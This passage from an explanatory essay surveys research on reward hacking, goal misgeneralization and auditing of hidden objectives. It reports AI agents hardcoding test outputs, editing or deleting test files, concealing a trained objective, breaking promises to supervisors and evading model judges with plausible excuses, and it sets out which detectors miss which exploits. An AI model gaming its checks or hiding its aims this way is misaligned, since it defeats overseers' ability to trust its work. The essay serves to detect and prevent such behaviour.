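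*P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))*

If *A* is a broad description, and *A₁* and *A₂* are separate, narrower descriptions that together cover the same ground, then

*s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)*

Breaking a category into pieces therefore tends to raise its judged probability, because people think of evidence for the pieces that the broad name did not bring to mind. Suppose a designer's support is 2 for "the agent exploits a simulator bug" and 6 for everything else. The judged probability of a simulator bug is 2/8, or 25 percent. If asked separately about collision bugs, movement bugs and other simulator bugs, the designer might assign each a support of 1. The total support for simulator bugs would then be 3, and their judged probability would rise to 3/9, or 33 percent, without any new information about the simulator.

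This violates Bradley's rule that dividing an item should leave its total probability unchanged. Support theory describes what people do, and the fault-tree results fit it well because "all other problems" is the broadest description on the tree and brings the least to mind.

"It may exploit the environment" resembles that last branch. Reading it doesn't bring any particular exploit to mind, but the reader may feel that the subject is covered because the list has a line for it. This is an inference from the experiments, since the students and mechanics were dividing up delays, not inventing exploits. The inference seems safe because availability concerns which causes come to mind, and a designer starting a project needs possible exploits to come to mind.

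Readers may also misjudge dangers when a list divides some headings more finely than others. A list like TRACE, with six kinds of test modification, may lead them to overestimate test editing relative to a danger that has only one entry. Designers can guard against both errors by dividing every heading to about the same depth and marking any heading without specific entries as unexamined.

### An audit that worked from a list

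Wang and colleagues nearly automated the crossing procedure. They checked by hand that their eight flaw patterns covered every past case they had reviewed, and turned the patterns into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders. For one item, the builders run an agent that gives only empty answers, since any task on which it scores above zero has a flaw.

Going through such a checklist by hand is slow, so they built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in their experiments) through three stages. First, the agent maps the benchmark's scoring code, task files and every point where an agent's output reaches the evaluator, which corresponds to listing the parts. Then it must report each of the eight patterns as present, absent or uncertain, with evidence from the code. Finally, it tries to build a working exploit and runs it through the benchmark's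 official entry point, without first changing the benchmark.

The team audited ten popular benchmarks in areas including programming, web browsing and desktop computing. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. It produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. The total number of flaws is a limited measure of severity, because most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw that affects every task could make a score meaningless, while dozens of single-task flaws might hardly change it.

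The researchers then had a second coding agent patch the flaws and let BenchJack attack again. After one round of patching, almost all the original exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of tasks it could hack fell by more than half on only four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). The team ran three rounds on those four. The share fell with every round and ended below 10 percent on each, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of patching on the other benchmarks to basic design decisions, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process, which a patch to the code cannot reverse.

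Zero here means that BenchJack found no more flaws in these two benchmarks. It checked for the same eight patterns in all three rounds, so a ninth kind of flaw could have gone undetected. The fault-tree results are a reason to take that possibility seriously, though it is not known whether a coding agent neglects missing branches as people do.

It is also unclear how much the list contributed. A strong coding agent might have found most of the flaws without it, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison with the same agent working without the eight patterns. BenchJack has a mode that skips the mapping and the scan and goes straight to building an exploit, but they used it for none of their results.

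*Terminal Wrench* tested a broad instruction, to pass a task without solving it as intended. In the first stage, Bercovich and colleagues ran more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks and found at least one hack on 395 (21 percent). They sorted the hacks into categories only afterwards.

The difference between this 21 percent and BenchJack's near-perfect scores shouldn't be credited to the list, because the tasks and models also differed, and BenchJack read the evaluator's code in order to build one exploit for as many tasks as possible. But the 21 percent result shows that agents can get from a very broad idea to thousands of specific exploits if they can try things and see what works. A designer thinking about a system before training gets no such feedback, and probably needs the list more.

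A fair test would take few resources by the standards of this research. Researchers would run the same agent on the same benchmarks with the same budget under three conditions: with no list, with the sentence "look for ways to game the score", and with the eight patterns. They would then count the exploits that work in each condition.

### A robot that walked without its feet

Even people who know of a close precedent don't always think of the next case. In a standard robotics task, a simulated humanoid must learn to move forward as fast as possible. The simulation usually restarts when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and keeps thrashing on the ground from obscuring the good steps that came before it.

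Batra and colleagues (2024) wanted to find many different ways of walking rather than one best way. They described each gait by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). In their account to Dharna and colleagues, they explain that zero had seemed unreachable because a walker whose feet never touch the ground made no sense. But when they removed the height limit, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, which gave both feet values near zero.

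A six-legged robot had done much the same in 2015, when it turned upside down and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. Its algorithm, like the later team's, collected many ways of moving instead of searching for a single best one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* had retold the story in 2018, so anyone working on the humanoid could have read it.

The team ran the experiment because of the broad idea that a robot may find strange ways to move, but it had not applied that idea to its own measurement. Considering "foot contact" together with "faulty or unrealistic rules" leads one to notice that the sensor registers only feet. The team could then have asked what else a humanoid could move on if both feet read zero. The short list of answers would have included the hips, along with the back, knees and hands.

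Missing it did the team no harm, since they were looking for variety and found it. The example is still useful for the final step of the procedure. "It wants to walk forward" and "it wants to move forward on whatever works" predict the same behavior while the height limit is in place, and only someone who has written down both will see that their predictions could differ once the limit is removed.

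### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the other case, in which the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but nobody found this very alarming.

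With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI traced the cause in three steps:

1. *Where the word appeared.* ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy", a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". That works out to about 78 times as many goblins per response as elsewhere.
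2. *What had rewarded it.* OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favored the creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.
3. *Why it had spread.* The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as training went on, mentions rose in nearly the same proportion without them.

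OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. It also described a loop that can strengthen such a habit, in which developers reuse a model's own answers as examples in later training. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

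The general idea that a model may please a judge of style with surface features was hardly new. By applying the category "misled judges" to the Nerdy reward, a designer could have made a fairly specific prediction before training, that the model would overuse some expression the reward happened to favor. Nobody could have derived the word "goblin" from that prediction, rather than "quark" or "wizard". But comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and counting which words were more common in the high-scoring ones, would probably have found it. OpenAI did much the same with Codex, after users and employees had already supplied the word to look for.

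The sentence about an overused expression was also a better guide than the word "goblin". Further searching turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which a hypothesis about goblins alone would have missed. But one about animals in general would have been too broad, because most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

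## Testing goal hypotheses stated broadly or narrowly

Two candidate goals can lead to the same behavior, as they did for the simulated humanoid. Testers can then tell the goals apart only by changing the setting to one where they would lead to different behavior.

The level of detail in a goal hypothesis determines which changes to the setting are useful for testing it. A hypothesis about one instance makes precise predictions near the place where the behavior occurred and hardly any elsewhere. A broader hypothesis still applies when that place is removed, but its predictions often match those of rival hypotheses.

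### A thought experiment with the boat

Nobody is known to have run the following tests on the boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners, and the probabilities are only illustrative. At least three candidate goals fit what the boat did:

- *Maximizes score:* it does whatever earns the most points.
- *Hits targets:* it goes after targets, even if something else would earn more.
- *Circles this lagoon:* it steers around this stretch of water, whatever is in it.

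Suppose testers leave the trained boat as it is and change the game. They could stop the targets from reappearing, or close off the lagoon and start the boat outside it. They could also make finishing the course score more points than any amount of circling, but the boat can't respond to a scoring change it has no information about. The table therefore includes this change twice, and the last row assumes that the boat can read and remember the score, and that it has already crossed the finish line once and detected the jump in score.

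| Change | What the testers look for | Maximizes score | Hits targets | Circles this lagoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets stop reappearing | The boat leaves the lagoon once the targets are gone | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| The lagoon is closed | The boat hits targets elsewhere instead of pushing at the barrier | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Finishing pays more, and the boat has no way of knowing | The boat finishes the course | 2% | 2% | 2% |
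| Finishing pays more, and the boat has seen the score jump | The boat finishes the course | 60% | 10% | 5% |

None of the probabilities is close to 100 percent, because a boat in unfamiliar water may get lost. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) distinguishes this kind of failure, where an agent loses its competence in a new setting, from goal misgeneralization, where it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. If a boat drifts into a wall, the testers learn little about what it was pursuing.

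Suppose the testers start by assigning probabilities of 30 percent to "maximizes score", 30 percent to "hits targets" and 40 percent to "circles this lagoon". They stop the targets from reappearing, and the boat leaves. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching entry in the first row gives 0.24, 0.24 and 0.02, which add up to 0.5. Dividing each product by that sum gives new probabilities of 48, 48 and 4 percent. If the boat had kept circling the empty lagoon, the new probabilities would have been 12, 12 and 76 percent.

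The result nearly rules out the narrowest hypothesis and leaves the other two tied. Repeating the test or closing the lagoon wouldn't break the tie; only the test in the last row can. If the boat finishes the course after seeing the score jump, the probability of "maximizes score" rises to 85 percent and that of "hits targets" falls to 14 percent.

"Games the reward" has no column because it covers all three. With these starting shares, it gives the boat a 50 percent chance of leaving the lagoon, so neither outcome could be evidence against it.

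All these tests use a frozen policy, a trained network with learning switched off. The testers could instead change the game so that targets no longer reappear, then train a new boat on it. If the new boat raced properly, they would learn that reappearing targets had made circling rewarding, but not whether the old boat was after points or targets, because the new boat never had the old one's goal. Retraining is the right test for claims about the reward, such as the claim in the post by Krakovna and colleagues on DeepMind's blog that rewarding the boat for targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles. That claim could be true even if no boat had ever learned to circle.

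### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran experiments on frozen policies. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past deadly obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. This reward is correctly specified, so the case is not specification gaming. But in every training level, the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end would have led to the same behavior.

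Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

"Go to the end" still combined two hypotheses, because a tall wall always stood at the end. The agent might have learned to move right or to move to the wall. To distinguish these, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time, which favors "move right".

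The system also had a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead and guided the training of the part that chose actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so even describing the system as having a single goal was too coarse.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone testing "it wants the coin" should therefore first work out how often an indifferent agent would collect the coin, then predict a rate well above that.

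Langosco and colleagues also trained new agents on different mixtures of levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. These results show which training levels teach an agent to seek the coin, but they aren't evidence about what the original agent had learned.

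Someone had to think of the hypothesis "go to the end" before anyone could test it by moving the coin. Since at least 2016, people had publicly discussed the general worry that a trained system might pursue a stand-in for its intended goal, and the published description of the game gave the coin's fixed position. According to the paper's list of contributions, two of the researchers had independently proposed demonstrating the general problem, and a third, Lee Sharkey, suggested the family of games and conceived the CoinRun test. In this case, the broad category clearly helped people generate a specific hypothesis, because they set out to find a game where the category would apply.

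Other examples arose without anyone designing them. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert agent, shown as a red blob, visited them in the correct order, and following it earned reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert too, although it could observe that it was receiving negative reward. This behavior counted against two hypotheses about the agent's goal, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "get as much reward as possible".

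In the same post, the language model Gopher had to ask for the values of any unknowns before evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each of its ten worked examples had two unknowns, so the examples fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "ask at least one question". When given expressions with no unknowns, Gopher asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?"

### Habits left out of training

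Investigators who find many odd habits in a model have to decide whether each is separate or all of them come from one goal. Anthropic researchers set up such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective.

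Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. First they trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and Python code with variable names in the wrong style. Next they trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases. They held out five biases from this second stage by removing every example in which any of them applied. Finally they trained the model to hide its objective.

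The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five practiced and five held out. The held-out biases distinguish a broad hypothesis from a list of instances. If the model has learned to do whatever it believes reward models like, it should exploit all ten biases, but if it has only picked up a collection of habits, it should show only the five it practiced.

The outcome depended on the training method. One version of the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and it exploited both the practiced and the held-out biases more often than before this stage. Another learned by imitating only the better answers, and it exploited the practiced biases more often but the held-out ones less often. An investigator who looked only at practiced biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, would have seen both models exploit them and had no reason to suspect different causes.

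The broad hypothesis should still be narrowed. All five held-out biases had been in the first set of documents. In another test, the researchers put a news article in the prompt that revealed a new reward-model preference, for bullet points or particular words, and compared its effect with that of preferences attributed to people, such as an academic reviewer. The Llama model followed the reward model's preference only slightly more than the people's preferences, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. This model therefore fits "it exploits the biases it learned about in training" better than "it does whatever it believes reward models like". The difference grew by 11 percentage points over training for a version built on Anthropic's Haiku model, so the broad hypothesis may fit that version.

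Auditors also need to know how specific an answer must be. *AuditBench* turns the game into a benchmark of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. An AI agent investigates a model and submits up to ten predictions, and a second AI judges whether any of them strongly implies the true behavior. The judge's instructions rule out "vague or general observations". One of the benchmark's prompts gives "The model is biased" as an example of a bad answer; its example of a good one is that the model inserts arguments for nuclear energy into unrelated conversations. The investigating agent must name the behavior and its trigger, and check each suspicion against close variations and a neutral case.

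With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many text fragments for the target to complete, raised this to 58 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to come up with the right one. One of the 14 behaviors was becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. Some agents had summaries that directly described this rising enthusiasm, but they mistook it for sycophancy. They seem to have settled on a familiar category instead of asking what would happen over a longer conversation, where growing pep could have looked different from flattery.

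Another behavior was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Agents with chat access rarely found it. Other agents had a tool that made the target model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This suggested presenting work from people at different AI companies and comparing the feedback. Agents with the tool found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

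### Following the grader

A much broader hypothesis is that current models do what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the program that scores them. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart.

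They make two copies of a model and give them opposite beliefs. One copy trains on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing a list in Python (a compact "comprehension") and OpenAI's leadership prefers another (an explicit loop). For the second copy, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses comprehensions:

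*grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and leadership prefers loops − rate when the preferences are reversed*

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. As with the boat and the finish line, the test works only if the system knows what has changed. The researchers used training to tell the model about the change because a capable model might not believe a statement in the prompt, or might recognize it as a test.

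The experiment needed two opposing preferences because an earlier design with only one had failed. When taught a single preference, such as an EU law requiring comprehensions, even a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted it, reasoning that leadership must endorse the law.

The most striking results come from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The researchers tested two checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

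| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described leadership as preferring the opposite. The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before any of this training, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing had little effect, perhaps because the model already assumed it. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large gap for the late one.

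Results for coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, showed a similar pattern. The gap in the grader's favor grew during training, while results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

The researchers then applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to edit the test files. The narrow hypothesis, "it edits test files", describes this behavior well, but only the broader one, "it follows the grader", gives a reason to expect a change in how the models write lists. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model,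 it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so the broad hypothesis predicted a change that the narrow one could not, at least for gpt-oss-120b.

The broad hypothesis may not fit every model that cheats. Højmark and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the summary on OpenAI's blog, that a model may have learned one narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about its grader. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a tendency to hack generalizes from some coding problems to others much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. For a Qwen 3 model, a list of known tricks might be the better hypothesis.

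### Can a broad hypothesis fail?

Critics can object that a broad hypothesis fits any result. A model that follows its grader may behave well because it believes the grader checks for good behavior, or badly because it believes the grader doesn't mind. This problem also arises in practice. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues print, a model facing a conflict between grader and users sided with the users, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. The model was arguably following the grader, yet its visible choice counted as evidence that it wasn't.

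As with broad forecasts, the best reply is to state in advance what the system will do in a changed setting. For example, the prediction "Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader will differ by at least 30 points in the grader's favor" would have been wrong for the early o3 checkpoint on the promise test.

Anthropic applies a similar rule to written explanations of a model's behavior. Its Alignment Science Blog describes an automated pipeline that explains the causes of a behavior and produces experiments that edit the prompt. The explanations are often compelling but may be partly wrong, so the evaluation relies only on whether a specific edit changes the behavior.

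Even a small change to a prompt can test a rival explanation. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on finding the causes of worrying behavior, notes that a model may do something alarming because it is confused. If a model cheats because it has misunderstood what its users want, telling it what they want should reduce the cheating. Rogero reproduces figures from METR in which a model hacked its reward in 80 percent of attempts. The rate was 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, and 80 percent when the prompt asked it not to cheat. The round numbers suggest few attempts, so the increase may be chance, but the rate should have clearly dropped if the model was simply confused.

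The reply works only if people accept it when a prediction fails. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified all three correctly on short Python tasks. But on the three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed on average to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, partly because the original version had already favored the grader. They may well be right, but someone could defend a faulty measurement in the same way.

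They also acknowledge that getting reliable results took many rounds of adjusting the documents and the training, so if a new model showed no gap, nobody could be sure whether it was indifferent to its grader or the setup was poor. The remedy is to choose the setup beforehand. They did this for Redwood's two models by reusing the same documents and settings, which makes those results more persuasive than if they had found a gap after further adjustment.

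A successful test also separates only the hypotheses it was built to separate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides reward-seeking into several related motives, including seeking a high reward for the current task, seeking reinforcement of each individual action, and seeking deployment regardless of reward. A preference for the grader over leadership is compatible with all of these. To separate seeking reward on the current task from seeking deployment, a tester would need a task where the highest-scoring answer makes deployment less likely.

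## Choosing checks and fixes for a class or for an instance

Testers have to name the rival goals before they can find out which one a system is pursuing, but developers who only want to catch gaming or make it harder can sometimes do so without naming any exploit.

### Checks that work without naming the exploit

A programmer who gives a coding agent some tests can keep others back. A program that does no more than pass the visible tests will usually fail these held-out tests, whatever trick it uses. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark on this idea. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the data format JSON, about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests exercise each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features that the written specification already requires. The measure is

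*gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed*

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. This figure is for the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, so it describes bad runs rather than typical ones. Code size is a rough guide, accounting for about a fifth of the variation.

One task was to write a compiler that translates C source code into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up each program and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out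 ones, but the search procedure selected the version with the higher visible score. The held-out tests exposed the table even though they were not designed to detect one.

Such a broad check can detect a gap but not identify its cause. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, but they read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked on their own but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping results could not find columns that came from joining two tables. This looks more like poor engineering than a deliberate exploit, and it needs a different fix.

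Held-out tests also require a good idea of what a correct program does. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite checks only valid programs, so holding back part of it would not have exposed the problem. Someone had to think of testing invalid programs, but did not have to predict how a model might game a test.

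*ImpossibleBench* changes tests so that they contradict the written task. For example, a test for a function that recognizes prime numbers might require that 7 not be prime. Agents are instructed to follow the written task, so any pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of one set of these tasks based on real software repairs, but only 2.9 percent of a comparable set based on contest problems.

Counting passes on impossible tasks is a slightly imperfect way to measure cheating. A few programs passed even when the agents couldn't see the tests, apparently because the agents had written code that allowed for unexpected cases. The count also misses failed attempts to cheat, as Gabor and colleagues point out. And because the method measures an agent's tendency to cheat on impossible tasks, it can't show whether an agent cheated when writing a particular program for a real task.

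### Three detectors on the same benchmark

In their benchmark EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting reward hacking. The table lists them from narrowest to broadest. The figures for the judge cover only Codex and Claude Code.

| Detector | What triggers it | What it caught | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-file edits | Any change to the two test files, or their deletion | One edit by Gemini CLI, plus five deletions after the tests had passed | Cannot detect hardcoded answers |
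| Held-out tests | A program passes every visible test and fails a hidden one | Seven hacks and three heuristic solutions | Flagged four honest programs and missed about half the hacks |
| A model as judge (GPT-5) | The model reads the problem and the final program and suspects a hack | Every known hack on problems with sound tests | One false alarm on those problems; two false alarms and two misses on the nine problems with faulty tests |

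Held-out tests added little. Gabor and colleagues had drawn them at random from the same pool as the visible tests, so a program that exploited a peculiarity of the pool could pass both, as three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions did. Some agents hardcoded only a few cases and failed even the visible tests, so there was no gap between visible and held-out results to detect. The four legitimate programs failed held-out tests because they were too slow for a large input or missed an unusual case. The judge had already recognized these programs as legitimate, so the held-out tests mostly gave the reviewers extra work.

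SpecBench's held-out tests were more useful because they were a different kind of test from the visible ones. A random held-out sample can check for memorization, but held-out tests that combine features also check whether those features work together.

The narrowest detector was still useful. Gemini CLI removed the time limit from the test script, but the program it submitted was correct even by the original script. Held-out tests could not have caught the edit, and neither could a judge that read only the final program.

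The judge's good record is based on 12 confirmed hacks in 308 submissions, all of them solutions to short contest problems. In *ImpossibleBench*, model judges caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on larger software projects. In one case, the task was to stop a program from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the old name. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct code, then undid it after the test failed. It described the change as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted this explanation.

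Deshpande and colleagues tested detection on a wider range of hacks. Their dataset TRACE contains 517 coding sessions, 249 of them clean. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45 percent when it judged each session alone and 63 percent when it could compare several. Comparing sessions is also a broad check, because the model looks for sessions that stand out and doesn't need a list of exploits.

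The "detection rate" is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks found. It combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases the model finds, averaged over hacked and clean sessions. A coin toss would score about 50 percent on an evenly divided set, so 45 percent is a poor result. Claude Opus 4.5 was never wrong when it flagged a session on its own, but it flagged very few.

When the judge models detected a hack, they described test tampering fairly well but did much worse with style manipulation, leaked information, and misuse of tools. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the judgments and found three common reasons for missed hacks: the user in the session had accepted the hack, the agent had openly admitted it, or the judge had classified degenerate code as merely bad engineering. A more explicit definition of reward hacking did not fix the last problem. A developer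 could respond by giving the judges a narrower instruction, such as to ignore whether the user was satisfied.

### Fixes that close one route or many

After hiders ran away forever with a wall, the hide-and-seek designers made two fixes. The narrow one enclosed the arena with walls, and the broad one penalized agents according to how far outside it they went. Dharna and colleagues suppose the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls. The designers didn't need to predict how agents might get out, because the penalty depended only on where they ended up.

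Box surfing still appeared despite the penalty on agents for leaving the arena, since a seeker riding a box to a shelter stays inside. Hiders also pushed ramps out through the wall, which the penalty would not have discouraged. The penalty covered every way an agent could leave, but no other bad outcome. A designer who wants a broad fix therefore still has to choose which outcome to rule out.

In the StarCraft experiments, the designers changed the boundary rules so that agents could no longer leave the fighting to the game's built-in AI. A penalty whenever the built-in AI took over would also have covered cases that did not involve the boundary, but it would have relied on agents learning to avoid the penalty. Narrow patches can also leave other flaws exploitable, as when BenchJack found new exploits after the first round of patching.

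One narrow fix for coding agents is to make the test files read-only. In *ImpossibleBench*, this worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from special-casing the tests or redefining equality so that comparisons passed. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, whatever the technique, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

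Showing agents more tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked the signal, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard.

### What to put in the instructions

In 2025, instructions did not look like a promising fix for cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes adding four instructions to a task on which OpenAI's o3 often cheated, with 20 runs for each. Asking o3 to use the intended method or not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still cheated in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. It probably cheated despite understanding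 that users did not want it to. When asked about one of its plans to cheat on another task, o3 answered ten times out of ten that the plan did not fit what the user intended.

BlueDot published a one-week replication from its project sprint, which at first had a similar result. o3 cheated in all ten runs, and telling it explicitly to train a model and not copy the reference model did not help. Adding one line that threatened disqualification for any cheating reduced the count to three in ten. The general threat worked better than the specific prohibition here, but ten runs are too few to support a rule.

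*ImpossibleBench* compared four prompts on contest problems with contradictory tests. All four forbade changing the tests. With the loosest, which also told the agent to pass them all, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time. The strictest told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to tailor its code to pass. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1 percent of the time and o3 33 percent. On larger software projects, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66 percent with a looser prompt to 54 percent with the strict one.

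The closest test of general against specific wording is *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026). Gomez ran eight recent models on nine EvilGenie problems with faulty tests. The general instruction defined reward hacking as any approach that passes the evaluation without a correct, general solution. A longer policy repeated this definition and added seven named kinds of hack, with examples as specific as redefining comparison operators. Gomez also gave some agents a tool for reporting a problem to a human reviewer.

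| What the agents received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| The general definition | 16.9% |
| A reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The definition and the list of hacks | 9.7% |
| The definition, the list and a reporting tool | 5.3% |

The list seems to have helped. But the general definition was a few lines in the prompt, while the policy was a separate file that the agents had to comply with, so how the instructions were delivered may explain part of the difference. Naming a hack also did not reliably prevent it. The policy named both hacks that Gomez measured, and in the runs with the policy alone, hardcoding fell from 50 cases to 12, while tampering with the test files fell only from 35 to 23.

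The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated in 24 percent of runs with no instruction, 49 percent with the general definition and 31 percent with the full policy. Six of the eight models stopped cheating when they had both the policy and the reporting tool. The tool was useful partly because nobody had to know the fault in advance to use it. Agents filed 154 reports, and all but one identified the actual defect.

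### Asking for the hack during training

Developers can also change what a model learns from a hack. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then remove it when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often kept the capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

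They then compared general and specific wording. Models trained to write insecure code often become malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The general prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect, and so did a specific one describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors. A similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not work. The wording could therefore be general or specific, as long as it described the behavior.

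A second experiment showed that a prompt can be too broad to work well. The researchers trained a model to misbehave only when a particular string of characters, the trigger, appeared in the user's message. Prompts that called the assistant evil without mentioning a trigger did much less to prevent the misbehavior than prompts that named the exact string or said the assistant was evil only when the message contained "an unusual token". On the four-step scale, the broad category was too wide here, and something like the exploit class was enough.

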